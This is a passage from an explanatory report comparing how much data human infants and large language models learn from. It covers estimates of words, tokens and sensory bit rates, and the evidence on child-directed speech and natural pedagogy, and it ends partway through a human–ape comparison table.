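# Raw, Prepared or Standardised: What Data Human Infants Learn From, and What It Implies for Data-Efficient Machines

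## What counts as data for an infant and for a machine

Human children learn to talk, and to anticipate how objects and people behave, within their first few years. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also learn language from examples, but they need far more of them. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) estimate in *Baby Scale* that a child receives 10 million to 100 million words during early development, while a modern language model usually receives 1 trillion to 10 trillion. On these figures, the model gets between ten thousand and a million times as many words as the child, a difference researchers call the data gap.

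Some explanations attribute children's efficient learning to their data. Caregivers may prepare the data, the child's own body may select them, or every child may be able to count on receiving the same essentials. The rival explanation is that the data are ordinary and the child is a better learner. Which explanation is right matters to engineers as well as psychologists, because engineers could copy good data fairly soon but would have to invent a better learner.

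### The size of the gap

Nobody has recorded everything a child hears, so word counts for children are extrapolated from samples. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated a soft upper bound of about a million words a month, and about a tenth of that for children who grow up with little talk around them. Reading two or three books a week adds perhaps ten million words a year.

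For the models, Frank used GPT-3, from 2020. Training sets have grown considerably since then. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion for the largest recent model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

| Learner | Language received |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old, lower bound | 6 million words |
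| Five-year-old, upper bound | 60 million words |
| Twenty-year-old who does not read, lower bound | 30 million words |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot, upper bound | 400 million words |
| GPT-3 | 500 billion tokens |
| Llama 3 | 15 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion tokens |

A token, the unit of text that a language model processes, is a short word, a piece of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) assumes 1.3 tokens to a word. At that rate, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens come to about 25 trillion words, or roughly 400,000 to 4 million times what a five-year-old has heard. According to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, someone would have to speak 2,000 words a second, day and night, to give a child even one trillion words by the age of 13. Twenty-five trillion would take more than 50,000 words a second.

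The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts the text into tokens, but this variation matters little beside the hundred-thousand-fold gap between infants and machines. The model Motif 3 was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, and *Motif 3* (2026) notes that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion, at least a fifth more, under any of the other tokenizers in its comparison.

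It is harder to find out what the tokens contain. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 openly available model releases. Thirty-seven met the audit's standard for disclosing the size of the training data, but only three met it for disclosing the mix of subject areas. Anyone who argues that children get *better* data than machines is therefore relying on partial samples of what children experience and on training data whose contents are largely undescribed.

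A word and a token may also not be the same sort of thing. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) points out that people meet words in a rich setting, while models get bare text. The data gap between children and models looks quite different if one counts the bytes that reach a child's eyes instead of the words that reach the ears. The view that infants learn from a vast raw stream starts from that observation.

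### Data efficiency, and two ways to measure it

Data efficiency, often called sample efficiency, means how little data a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. Comparisons between learners therefore depend heavily on the level each must reach. Frank warns that researchers often test language models on complex reasoning and children on simple tasks with plenty of support, so part of the apparent gap between them may come from the tests.

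Grammar shows how much the choice of test can matter. Researchers usually test a model's grammar with minimal pairs, which are two almost identical sentences such as "The cups on the table are full" and "The cups on the table is full", and check which one the model rates as more probable. The model never has to explain a rule or answer a question, and guessing earns 50%. On BLiMP, a large collection of such pairs, the model GPT-BERT scored 81% after training on a 10-million-word corpus and 86% with 100 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). *Reading Without a Reader* reports 80.5% for a model from the Pythia family that had processed some 230 billion words. The two evaluations may not have used identical sentences, so the comparison is loose, but GPT-BERT reached about the same score as the Pythia model with a corpus some 20,000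 times smaller.

The gap has not closed. The same retrospective finds that no model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently reaches human level on any test of syntax. Children also learn more than grammar. Frank observes that a child who has heard comparatively little language can still learn the rules of a new board game at school, while the language models of 2023 could produce little beyond incoherent autocomplete when trained on human-sized corpora.

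A second ambiguity is whether to count all the data a learner needs from birth or only the extra data an experienced learner needs for one new skill. In machine learning, the long first stage is called pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text in general. Fine-tuning then adapts the pretrained model to a particular task through further training, while in-context learning adapts it using only a few examples in the prompt.

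People often confuse the two quantities. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but only after 16 years of watching things move. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel responds that machines look inefficient on both counts. Even counting those 16 years, Patel estimates, self-driving systems have needed at least a thousand times more data. Patel adds that AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill, while an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors. In-context learning complicates this argument, because a pretrained model can sometimes pick up a new task from a handful of examples. The amount of extra data needed presumably depends on how far the skill is from what the model has already learned.

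Children seem to need less data to learn each new thing as they gain experience. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) compared how vocabulary grows with input in children and language models. Children's learning sped up as input accumulated, while the models, including those trained on child-directed speech, got constant proportional returns on additional data. Children may therefore acquire some of their efficiency as they learn, rather than being born with it or owing it to the data.

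### One cup, five stages

Suppose a parent picks up a cup, holds it out to a ten-month-old and says "Here's your cup." Something can alter the data at five or more points between the world and the infant's learning.

The home first limits what an infant can experience. It determines whether there are cups, which language the adults speak, and how often someone is around to hand things over. Hardly any of this is there to teach the infant.

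Then the caregiver presents an object, choosing it from a cluttered kitchen, bringing it close and naming it in a three-word sentence. The caregiver probably also speaks slowly and at a high pitch. Speech addressed to a child is called child-directed speech, and it is usually shorter and more repetitive than adult conversation. Speech the infant hears when the caregiver chats with a neighbour is called overheard speech.

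The infant's head and eye movements narrow the data further. The cup may be nearby while the infant stares at the dog. The psychologist Linda Smith studies this stage by recording the world from the learner's point of view with cameras, audio recorders and motion sensors, as AIhub (2024) describes. This stage overlaps with the caregiver's. In Indiana University's account of one head-camera study, Smith suggests that infants turn towards things they can see well and that caregivers tend to put them in places where they like to look.

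The sense organs then pass on only part of what arrives. A young infant's eyes produce a blurrier picture than an adult's, so the infant may not see the pattern on the cup even when looking straight at it.

The last factor is attention. Cristia (2020), in *Language input and outcome variation as a test of theory plausibility*, uses "filter" for an inborn perceptual or attentional mechanism that lets in certain aspects of the environment and sends them to the right learning process. The same sentence might supply two processes at once, with the sounds of "cup" going to the one that finds words and the sound of the voice going to the one that tells speakers apart.

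Learning begins only now, and it depends on the learner's prior, which is what a learner assumes, or is built to expect, before seeing the data in question. The word "cup" could mean the cup, its handle, its colour, drinking, or the act of giving. Suppose sixteen meanings fit the first event and each later event rules out half of those remaining. The infant then needs four more events to reach a single meaning. An infant who expects new words to name whole objects might discard twelve of the sixteen at the start and need only two more events. But a parent who cleared the table and held up the cup by itself might eliminate the same twelve. The two infants would appear to learn equally fast, though one relied on a prior and the other on prepared data. This is the main reason why watching children cannot settle the matter alone.

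### Raw, preprocessed, standardised

Data are preprocessed if someone or something has selected, simplified, ordered or labelled them before they reach the learner, and raw otherwise. Unless the text names another source, a caregiver does the preprocessing. In the cup scene, the parent did at least three of these four things, counting the word "cup" as a label for what the infant sees.

Standardised data are input whose essential content is the same for every learner. One infant gets a steel cup and a Tamil word, another a plastic cup and an English one, but both learn that a cup falls when they let go of it. In machine learning, the term instead means data in one fixed format. Engineers resize every picture to the same number of pixels, or split every text with the same tokenizer, whatever the content. Human sense organs standardise in roughly this second way. Healthy ears turn all sound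 into the same sort of nerve signal, but two children with equally good ears may hear quite different amounts of speech.

All three labels can therefore apply to the same childhood. The home may be raw, what the caregiver offers preprocessed, the signal from the ear standardised in format, and the behaviour of falling objects standardised in content. Whether infants' data are raw depends on which stage is being described.

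Language models also learn from prepared data. Text reaches a model already divided into words, as Wilcox and colleagues note, while a child has to find the words in a continuous stream of sound. Developers then prepare the text further. For Solar Open 2, a Korean model, they cut a pool of 20 trillion tokens to 10 trillion by quality and rarity and fed it to the model in stages, an ordering called a curriculum (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026). If preparation explains the data gap, the child's kind of preparation must be much better than the engineers' kind.

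### Frank's three explanations

Frank proposes three explanations for the gap and says they may all be partly right. One is that evolution may have equipped infants from birth with core knowledge of objects, agents and events, or with brain wiring that quickly leads them to it. In the terms used here, this is a strong prior belonging to the learner.

Another is grounding. A child sees, touches and tastes the things that words refer to, while a language model has to infer what the world is like mostly from text. The last is social interaction. Children get much of their language in exchanges they take part in, and adults simplify some of it. Both place the advantage in the data, but at different stages. Grounding adds channels of input that word counts leave out, while social interaction changes what the caregiver presents.

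Frank's list includes little about how the infant's head and eyes select what the infant sees, or about content that every child is sure to receive. This report therefore covers these ideas as separate views below.

### What happens when a machine gets a child's data

An experiment might separate the prior from the data even if observation cannot. In controlled rearing, researchers keep the learner fixed and vary only what it is exposed to. This is impossible with children but easy with models. Feng and colleagues, for instance, trained the same types of model separately on transcripts from each of 20 English-speaking families. The yearly BabyLM challenge instead caps the data, at up to 100 million words in *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026), and invites entrants to improve the learner.

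Most of these models use self-supervised learning, which means they learn by predicting hidden or later parts of their own input. Given "Here's your", the model predicts the next word, compares its prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts itself. No human has to supply the answers. The same method works on video when part of the picture is hidden.

Such an experiment is more informative when the model succeeds than when it fails. Linguists have long argued from the "poverty of the stimulus": what children hear fits many possible grammars, yet children settle on the right one, so they must bring inborn constraints. Wilcox and colleagues reply that if a model without built-in linguistic bias learns the right generalisation from no more examples than a child gets, then the data *can* suffice, even if children do it some other way. If a model fails, the reason may be that it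 lacks the child's prior or that the recordings lack input the child had. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) pools the speech from many children's recordings and gets only 4.67 million words, whereas a single child may hear tens of millions.

Four views of what infants receive make different predictions. The first is that infants learn from a vast raw stream of sight and sound, so the small number of words they hear understates their data. James Betker argued along these lines in *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023). This view predicts that a general-purpose model will learn poorly from transcripts but approach a child's competence once it gets the full, unselected stream. The second view is that caregivers prepare the data, which predicts that a model should learn more from child-directed speech than from the same number of words of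 ordinary adult talk.

The view that the child's own body and behaviour select the data predicts that an hour of video from a camera on a child's head, which approximates what the child sees, should teach a model more than an hour from an adult's head. The video should perhaps teach it more still in the order in which the child lived it. The view that all children get the same essential data predicts that models trained on different children's records will learn much the same basic things, even when one record is several times longer than another.

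If the data are ordinary and the child is the better learner, none of these advantages should matter much, and a current model should fall well short of the child even when given a complete record of the child's experience.

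## The view that infants learn from a vast raw stream

When a parent says "Here's your cup," a ten-month-old hears three words. In the same two seconds, the infant also sees the cup turn in the parent's hand, hears the fridge hum and feels the edge of the high chair. Estimates of the data gap include only the three words. If the other sights, sounds and sensations are also data, children may never have been short of data.

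### Counting the senses in bits

Betker, in *On the efficiency of human intelligence*, calculated how much information a child would have to take in each second to match a language model's training data by the age of three. The model was Meta's Llama 65B, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, it takes 16 bits to specify each one, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The training text is therefore 22.4 trillion bits. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has about 47 million waking seconds in three years, and so would have to take in 474,000 bits per second.

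Betker put hearing at 160,000 bits per second, touch at 4 million and vision at 26 billion. The figure for vision treats each eye as a 576-megapixel camera that is equally sharp all over. Real eyes lose most of their detail and colour a few degrees from the centre of gaze, as the neurobiologists Zheng and Meister (2024) point out in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. Betker accepts that the brain uses only a small part of the 26 billion bits, but the argument holds even if that part is only a fifty-thousandth. Today, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would raise the break-even point to about 11 million bits per second, which hearing and touch together no longer reach.

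The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, counted what travels along the optic nerves, the cables of fibres that run from the eyes to the brain. The calculation has three steps:

- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds.
- The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them. At 10 bytes per second each (a byte is eight bits), they carry 20 million bytes per second.
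- Multiplying the two gives about 1.15 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, or 1,150 terabytes.

LeCun assumed that a language model trains on 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 20 terabytes. On these numbers, a child takes in more data than the model after about 300 waking hours, and more than 50 times as much by age four. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world, and much less from language.

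### The estimate with today's training sets

DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens take up 66 terabytes at two bytes each, which reduces the ratio of the child's data to the model's from more than 50 to about 17. At three bytes per token, which is closer to the size of ordinary English text, the ratio falls to about 12.

LeCun (2026) later made a much larger correction in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University. LeCun assumed 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 90 terabytes, and cut the rate for each nerve fibre from 10 bytes per second to one, which reduced the child's total to about 110 terabytes. LeCun still concluded that a four-year-old has seen more data than a language model, but the child's total is now only about a quarter larger. Most of the change comes from the tenfold cut in the fibre rate, since larger training sets account for only a factor of three.

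LeCun's new rate of eight bits per second per optic nerve fibre, down from 80, looks right. The review *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* gives measurements from the cells whose fibres make up the optic nerve. Two groups of guinea pig cells averaged 13 and 21 bits per second, and rabbit cells that responded to flashing spots of light carried only two or three. Zheng and Meister calculate that a very strong stimulus can drive a fibre to about 100 bits per second, so the old rate was close to the most a fibre could carry, while the new one is closer to what it normally carries.

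A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong about the gap in data efficiency uses the guinea-pig work to reach a similar rate, about 10 bits per second per fibre. It counts two eyes as 1.2 eyes because both see nearly the same scene. By this estimate, a child has received about 300 terabytes through the eyes by age 12. The largest openly documented training sets in the essay's comparison have 40 trillion tokens, which take up 80 terabytes, so the child has received about four times as much data. But text compresses well because readers can often guess the next letter. Allowing for this, English carries roughly one bit per character, or about four bits per token instead of 16, and the child has received about 15 times as much data.

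At the essay's rate, a four-year-old has received 86 terabytes over LeCun's 16,000 hours. That is slightly less than the storage size of DeepSeek's text and about five times the text's compressed size. So a four-year-old and a large language model have received roughly comparable amounts of data, if the optic nerve is the right place to count.

### From the eye to behaviour

The amount of visual data depends on where it is counted between the eye and the brain, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one point. Each eye has about 6 million cones, the light-sensitive cells for colour and detail, and Zheng and Meister estimate that together they can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. The optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits per second, so the eye compresses the picture at least tenfold before it reaches the brain. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's internal activity,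 puts the eye's output at a million bits per second, of which only 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex where most signals from the eyes arrive.

Behaviour is at the far end. A fast typist produces two words a second, each about five characters long, which is 10 bits per second at one bit per character. Zheng and Meister find similar rates in other activities. A blindfolded champion who memorises a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds takes in about 12 bits per second, and contestants who memorise long strings of binary digits take in about five. Reading is among the fastest, at 28 to 45 bits per second.

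The table applies each rate to the same 16,000 waking hours.

| Where one counts | Bits per second | Total by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10 billion | 72,000 terabytes |
| Cones of one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1.6 billion | 11,500 terabytes |
| Both optic nerves (LeCun, 2024 rate) | 160 million | 1,150 terabytes |
| Both optic nerves (LeCun, 2026 rate) | 16 million | 115 terabytes |
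| Output of the retina (*The restless brain*) | 1 million | 7 terabytes |
| Input layer of the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | 72 gigabytes |
| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 72 megabytes |

The totals differ by a factor of a billion, and DeepSeek's training text, at 99 terabytes, falls in the middle. The child can therefore appear to receive far more data than the model or far less, depending on which row one chooses. At 10 bits per second, the data from a child's first four years would fit on a CD. DeepSeek's training text, compressed, is about 230,000 times larger. That gap is comparable to the gap in words that the argument from the senses was supposed to explain away.

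*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that the rate in the bottom row covers only information that changes the outcome of a task, such as which key a person presses but not how hard. An infant may learn from watching a cup fall without doing anything about it, so the rate isn't an estimate of what a child learns from. The measurements also come mostly from practised adults.

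Zheng and Meister answer the objection that the brain learns from far more than people act on. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only vertical stripes. Because the kittens could tilt their heads, the stripes covered about 40 degrees of orientation instead of the usual 180. Even if the kittens' brains adapted perfectly, the change would amount to log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about two bits. Learning other general facts about images, such as how much fine detail they tend to contain, takes similarly little information, because these facts hold across the visual field and the brain need not learn them separately for each point.

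This answer is weaker than it looks, because the two bits measure what the kitten ended up knowing, which can be much less than the data it needed to find out. Whether a coin is fair or biased is one bit of information, but finding out may take hundreds of tosses. An infant also has to learn much more than the usual angle of edges, including what a cup looks like from behind and which person in the room is its mother.

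The brain's storage capacity sets a different limit. Zheng and Meister multiply about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells, by five bits each and get some 50 terabytes, which they call a vast overestimate. A four-year-old therefore cannot have stored all 115 terabytes that came along the optic nerves. The stream can still be useful, because a learner can adjust itself to each piece of data and then discard it. Language models learn this way and end up much smaller than their training text.

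### How much of the stream is repetition

Sensory data are also extremely repetitive. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on why people and neural networks learn so differently, dismisses the raw bit rate of the senses as meaningless for this reason. Its example is someone sitting in a room and staring at a computer screen, who sees nearly the same picture from one second to the next.

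Video compression gives a rough idea of how much data remains once the most obvious repetition is removed. According to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, a high-quality YouTube stream takes about 8 million bits per second. Sixteen thousand hours at that rate would come to 58 terabytes, about half of LeCun's revised figure and still more than three times DeepSeek's compressed text. So the estimate stays large even without the repetition that compression software can detect. But the software compresses each video separately, so it doesn't remove the repetition that comes from seeing the same kitchen every day.

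Counting in tokens reduces the estimate further. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* puts an image at the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. A child who took in one new 1,000-token image every waking second would have received 58 billion tokens by age four. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood with all the senses included. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are nearly 600 times the four-year-old's total. By this count, including the senses narrows the data gap a great deal but doesn't close it. No one knows how much an image token is worth compared with a text token.

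Betker replies that text is repetitive too, since people on the internet write about the same wars, diets and football matches day after day. Betker adds that repetition helps a learner find out what matters, because the learner stops noticing what never changes, and surprises stand out. This seems right up to a point. An infant who sees a tenth cup fall to the floor learns that the first nine were no accident, but probably learns very little from the ten-thousandth.

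Some of the stream has the opposite defect, because it is unpredictable and a learner doesn't need to predict it. When Fridman objected that language is already compressed and so holds more information per byte than vision, LeCun answered that the physical world is far richer than anything language can express. Later in the same interview, however, LeCun described a camera panning across a room. A model might predict that a wall comes next, but it cannot predict the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet, and these details take up many bytes. LeCun favours systems called joint embedding predictive architectures, which learn to predict an abstract summary of the scene that omits such details. If a good learner treats video this way, it discards most of the 110 terabytes, and the comparison with text is weak evidence of who has the better data.

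### Half an hour of YouTube

Researchers can test more directly whether children's advantage over machines is the sheer quantity of their data, because quantity is easy to supply. LeCun notes that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes. An AI company could collect that much video, equal to a child's first four years of viewing, in a morning.

V-JEPA 2, a video model built on LeCun's approach, has already trained on a million hours of unlabelled video, about 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. In *World Models*, LeCun says this family of models has "some level of common sense" about how objects behave, which is evidence that raw video can teach a machine some physics. But he also says in the lecture that a ten-year-old can clear the dinner table at the first attempt, and that no robot comes close to doing so.

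The test isn't quite fair. Internet video jumps from one stranger's home to another and cuts away when nothing is happening, and a model that only watches cannot tip the cup over. Head-camera video from children would come closer to the real stream. Still, 60 times the hours should compensate for some of this, and a defender of the raw stream has to explain why it hasn't. LeCun blames the usual methods. Models trained to predict every pixel produce a blur because they average over all the things that might happen next. According to Brown University (2026), LeCun regards the reliance on large language models as essentially a dead end and wants systems that can process noisy data from many kinds of input.

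That explanation is about the learner. The stream may well contain everything a child needs to know about cups, but no machine will learn it from the stream until someone builds one that can extract it.

### Blind and deafblind people

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain and artificial general intelligence, objected in the discussion of the LessWrong essay that if intelligence came from the huge volume of visual data, people who have never seen should be at a severe disadvantage. Byrnes recalled, without checking, that vision makes up more than 99% of the sensory data going to the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5%. Yet Byrnes thinks people born blind, and deafblind people, are basically as smart and competent as anyone else, except at tasks that need the missing sense. Byrnes concludes that any chart comparing children with language models should include blind and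 deafblind people, and should count the pictures that models now train on as part of the models' data.

Patel makes the same argument and extends it to language. Patel estimates that a hearing person takes in 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, and argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer but have the same general intelligence. Neither Byrnes nor Patel cites studies of blind or deaf people. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes a more guarded claim, that deaf and blind people do much worse at language tasks but their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, often remains normal.

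LeCun told a meeting in Paris that a four-year-old has seen as much data as the biggest language model, "and for blind children, it's touch", as reported by Brodsky in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. Whether touch can replace the missing visual data depends on data rates that nobody has established. If Byrnes is right that vision supplies 99% of sensory data, and LeCun's revised rate for vision is also right, a blind child receives only about one terabyte in four years through all the other senses, roughly a hundredth of what a large language model gets in text. Betker's figure for touch alone would give the child 29 terabytes, but it assumes that 4 million receptors each send something new every second, even those under clothing. The LessWrong essay includes a guess that the other senses together may add about as much data as vision does, in which case a blind child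 would lose only half the stream.

Touch is better defended by what it can teach than by how much data it carries. A blind infant who handles the cup can feel that it is solid and has an inside. The infant can also let go, feel it leave the hand, hear it hit the floor a moment later, and do this again whenever someone returns it. So touch, hearing and movement can teach much of what sight teaches about how objects behave, but more slowly, one object at a time and only within reach, and they convey nothing about colour. This supports the idea that children learn from their senses, but it undermines the claim that they need a vast stream of data to do it, because if a narrow channel is enough, most of the data in a wide one is unnecessary.

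The argument from blindness is limited because it concerns what people eventually learn, not how much data they need to learn it. Suppose a blind child took a year longer than a sighted child to understand that hidden objects still exist. Vision would then be unnecessary for learning this, but it would still speed up the learning by a year. Blind children also hear sighted people talk, so language may give them some of the information that sighted children get from vision.

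Deafblind people are the harder case for the raw-stream view, since they lack both sight and hearing, the senses that carry the most data. But they are also an awkward case for its critics, because their language input in childhood is usually about as far from raw data as a child's input can get. Unlike a hearing child, a deafblind child can hardly overhear a conversation, so somebody usually has to convey words through the child's hands, one at a time.

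## The view that caregivers prepare the data

Other people choose nearly every word that reaches a deafblind child. On a popular view of language development, parents shape the language that all children receive, though to a lesser degree. They keep sentences short, repeat them with small changes, name what is in front of the child and answer when the child babbles. If this makes learning easier, a child may learn as much from one word spoken to them as a machine learns from many words of internet text, and part of the data gap is a difference in quality.

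In 1997 the psychologist Patricia Kuhl and colleagues wrote that speech to infants has universal features "designed to promote language learning". Guevara-Rukoz, Cristia and colleagues quote this line in *Are words easier to learn from infant- than adult-directed speech?* (2017) and add that speech can be easy to understand without being good to learn from, and vice versa. For instance, hearing a word in many pronunciations makes it harder to recognise but may help an infant learn which differences between sounds don't matter.

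### Pitch, tempo and sentence length

The change in caregivers' voices is the easiest part of this preparation to measure. Cox, Bergmann and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review and Bayesian meta-analysis of the acoustic features*, pooled 88 studies and expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much speech samples ordinarily vary. Adults raised their pitch by 1.19 standard deviations when they spoke to infants, which implies that nearly nine in ten samples of infant-directed speech are higher-pitched than the average sample of adult conversation. They also spoke more slowly (1.11), lengthened their vowels (0.51) and varied their pitch more (0.46). Pitch, tempo and vowel length move back towards adult values as the infant grows.

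People recognise this way of speaking almost everywhere. Hilton et al. (2022) collected 1,615 recordings of speech and song from 410 people in 21 societies, and could tell from the sound alone which were addressed to infants. More than 51,000 listeners from 187 countries also guessed better than chance. The details vary between cultures. *Vocal communication across cultures* (Bryant, 2022) reports that fathers in Vanuatu raised their pitch but didn't slow down, while North American fathers did the opposite.

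A high voice by itself may mark speech as meant for the infant, but it doesn't simplify the data. Shorter sentences do more to prepare the data, because they give the infant less to process at once. *Segmentability Differences Between Child-Directed and Adult-Directed Speech* (Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues, 2019) gives the number of words and utterances in three collections of recordings, and dividing words by utterances gives the average length of an utterance.

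| Recordings | Words per utterance to children | Words per utterance to adults | Who the adults were |
|---|---|---|---|
| American English, laboratory | 3.8 | 7.4 | Experimenter |
| Japanese, laboratory | 3.5 | 6.4 | Experimenter |
| Canadian English, homes and daycare | 3.9 | 4.6 | Family, colleagues, visitors |

In all three collections, adults used fewer than four words at a time with children. Their utterances to an experimenter were nearly twice as long. But the adult utterances that the Canadian children could overhear in daily life were only about a fifth longer than those addressed to them. People probably speak more formally to a researcher than to their partner, so laboratory studies are likely to exaggerate how much parents simplify.

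### Repetition with small changes

Parents also repeat themselves, though often not word for word. "Where's your cup? There's your cup. Can you hold your cup?" is a variation set, a run of utterances that express much the same message in slightly different words. An infant who compares these sentences can notice that "your cup" stays together while the words around it change, which is evidence that the phrase is a unit. Sentences scattered over a week would contain the same evidence, but the infant would have to remember them all.

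Haga, Fukatsu and colleagues (2024) report in *BabyLM Challenge* that variation sets make up an estimated 20% to 40% of child-directed speech, and about half at most. They cite an experiment in which adults learning an artificial language found its sentences easier to parse when the sentences came in variation sets. They got mixed results when they trained a language model on artificial variation sets.

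Real child-directed speech is also less tidy than a language textbook. About 30% of it consists of fragments such as "To me" or "Oh how come?", according to research that Haga and colleagues cite. The review *Motherese in Interaction* notes that it contains many questions and single words. It isn't very repetitive over short stretches. In the Canadian recordings, ten consecutive words to a child included 8.9 different words on average, compared with 9.3 in speech between adults.

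### Objects, replies and familiar words

A name is most useful to an infant who is attending to the thing it names. *Social cognition* describes a typical teaching scene in which a mother catches her infant's eye, looks and points at an object, and names it. Psychologists call this shared focus joint attention. The mother can instead name whatever the infant is already looking at, so that the infant doesn't have to work out where she is looking. Or she can bring the object into view, like the parent who held out the cup.

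The wording of parents' sentences may help as well. Yurovsky, Yu and Smith (2012), in *Statistical Speech Segmentation and Word Learning in Parallel*, recorded parents and children at play and found two regularities in the parents' sentences. They conclude that the structure of child-directed speech makes finding words in a stream of sound and matching them to objects manageable at the same time. Each task helps with the other. For example, a string of syllables is more likely to be a word if the syllables keep occurring together and the same object keeps appearing with them.

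Caregivers also answer the infant, so some of the data depends on what the infant has just done. Marmosets, which are small monkeys, provide some evidence that the timing of these answers matters. Research reviewed in *The evolution of infant-directed communication* (Wegdell, Fryns and colleagues, 2025) found that young marmosets' calls developed better when their parents answered them, while the overall amount of calling around them made no difference. In human families, *Pause and utterance duration in child-directed speech* found that parents replied more slowly to children with smaller vocabularies. The study was descriptive, so the slow replies could be a cause or a result of the children's slower progress.

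Parents even seem to adjust their sentences to a child's progress on individual words. *Tailoring the Input to Children's Needs* found that the utterances in which parents used a particular word became shorter as the child came close to saying it, then longer again afterwards. Parents did this with children who heard normally and with children who had cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve electrically. In machine-learning terms, this is a curriculum that follows the progress of a single learner, whereas a language model's curriculum usually follows a schedule that engineers set in advance.

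Because parents adjust to the child, it is hard to tell how much their adjustments help. *Parental tuning of language input to autistic and nonspectrum children* cites a study in which children's language at one visit predicted their parents' language at the next. If parents of fast learners use richer language, they do so partly in response to the child's progress.

### Natural pedagogy

Prepared data would be more useful to infants who knew that it was meant for them. In their theory of natural pedagogy, the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely argue that infants do know this, in some sense, from very early on. According to the summary in *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy* (Mattos and Hinzen, 2015), the infant first notices a signal that someone is addressing it, then expects that person to refer to something, and takes what follows as information about that kind of thing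 in general. *Meaning as mentalization* lists eye contact, prompt replies in turn and child-directed speech as three such signals. Infants may recognise them from the age of four or five months.

Suppose a parent looks an infant in the eye, says "Look!" and drinks from a cup. An infant who merely watches might learn that this person drinks from this cup, but one who takes the eye contact as the start of a lesson might conclude that cups in general are for drinking. If the theory is right, the second infant could learn this from much less data, without seeing many people drink from many cups.

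The reduction in data needed would depend on the learner as well as the caregiver. The parent's look and voice act as labels, but they help only an infant whose prior gives them meaning. A model trained on a video of the same scene would first have to learn what eye contact implies.

Some experiments fit the theory well. *Social cognition* describes one in which infants quickly learned to turn on a light by touching a box with their head if the demonstrator had first made eye contact. Hardly any copied the action otherwise. Atsushi Senju and Csibra found that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze after eye contact or child-directed speech, but not after an animation had drawn their attention to the adult's face. *Learning Process of Gaze Following* reports that another team got the same result in Vanuatu, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on Western parenting.

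But eye contact may lead infants to follow an adult's gaze only because they find it interesting. In *Is ostension any more than attention?*, Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014) showed six-month-olds an adult who looked down and shivered before turning towards an object. The infants followed her gaze, as they did after eye contact, but not when she looked down without shivering. Shivering is not a teaching signal, and Szufnarowska and colleagues concluded that "one of the central pillars of natural pedagogy is false".

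Later work has not settled the matter. The systematic review *Do the Eyes Have It?* found only a few studies that compared eye contact directly with other ways of catching an infant's attention, and their results were inconsistent. *Ostensive signals support learning from novel attention cues during infancy* reports one result that supports the theory. Infants first saw a face that smiled and spoke to them, two puppets that talked to each other, or nothing. A flashing square then showed them where on a screen to look for an object. Being addressed helped the infants learn from the square.

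Even a clear result of this kind from the gaze experiments would leave the most valuable part of the theory untested. Following someone's gaze leads an infant to the right object, but the large reduction in the data an infant needs would come from generalising from one cup to all cups.

### Infants among the great apes

If prepared data help explain why humans learn language and other apes don't, human infants should receive much more prepared data than young apes do. Wegdell and colleagues compared what young humans and apes hear between the ages of 10 months and five years. They studied 27 children from small language communities in Nepal, Papua New Guinea, Peru and Switzerland, along with wild bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans.

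The researchers divided each observation into two-minute intervals. In each, they noted whether anyone vocalised to the infant and whether anyone nearby vocalised without addressing the infant. An ape's call usually counted as directed at the infant only if the caller faced the infant and the call had an apparent result, such as the infant coming closer. The table gives the average number of intervals with each kind of vocalisation per observation, adjusted for observation length.

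| Species | Vocalisations to the infant | Human rate as a multiple | Other vocalisations nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 19.42 | – | 18.67 |
| Chimpanzees | 0.28 | 69 | 6.24 |
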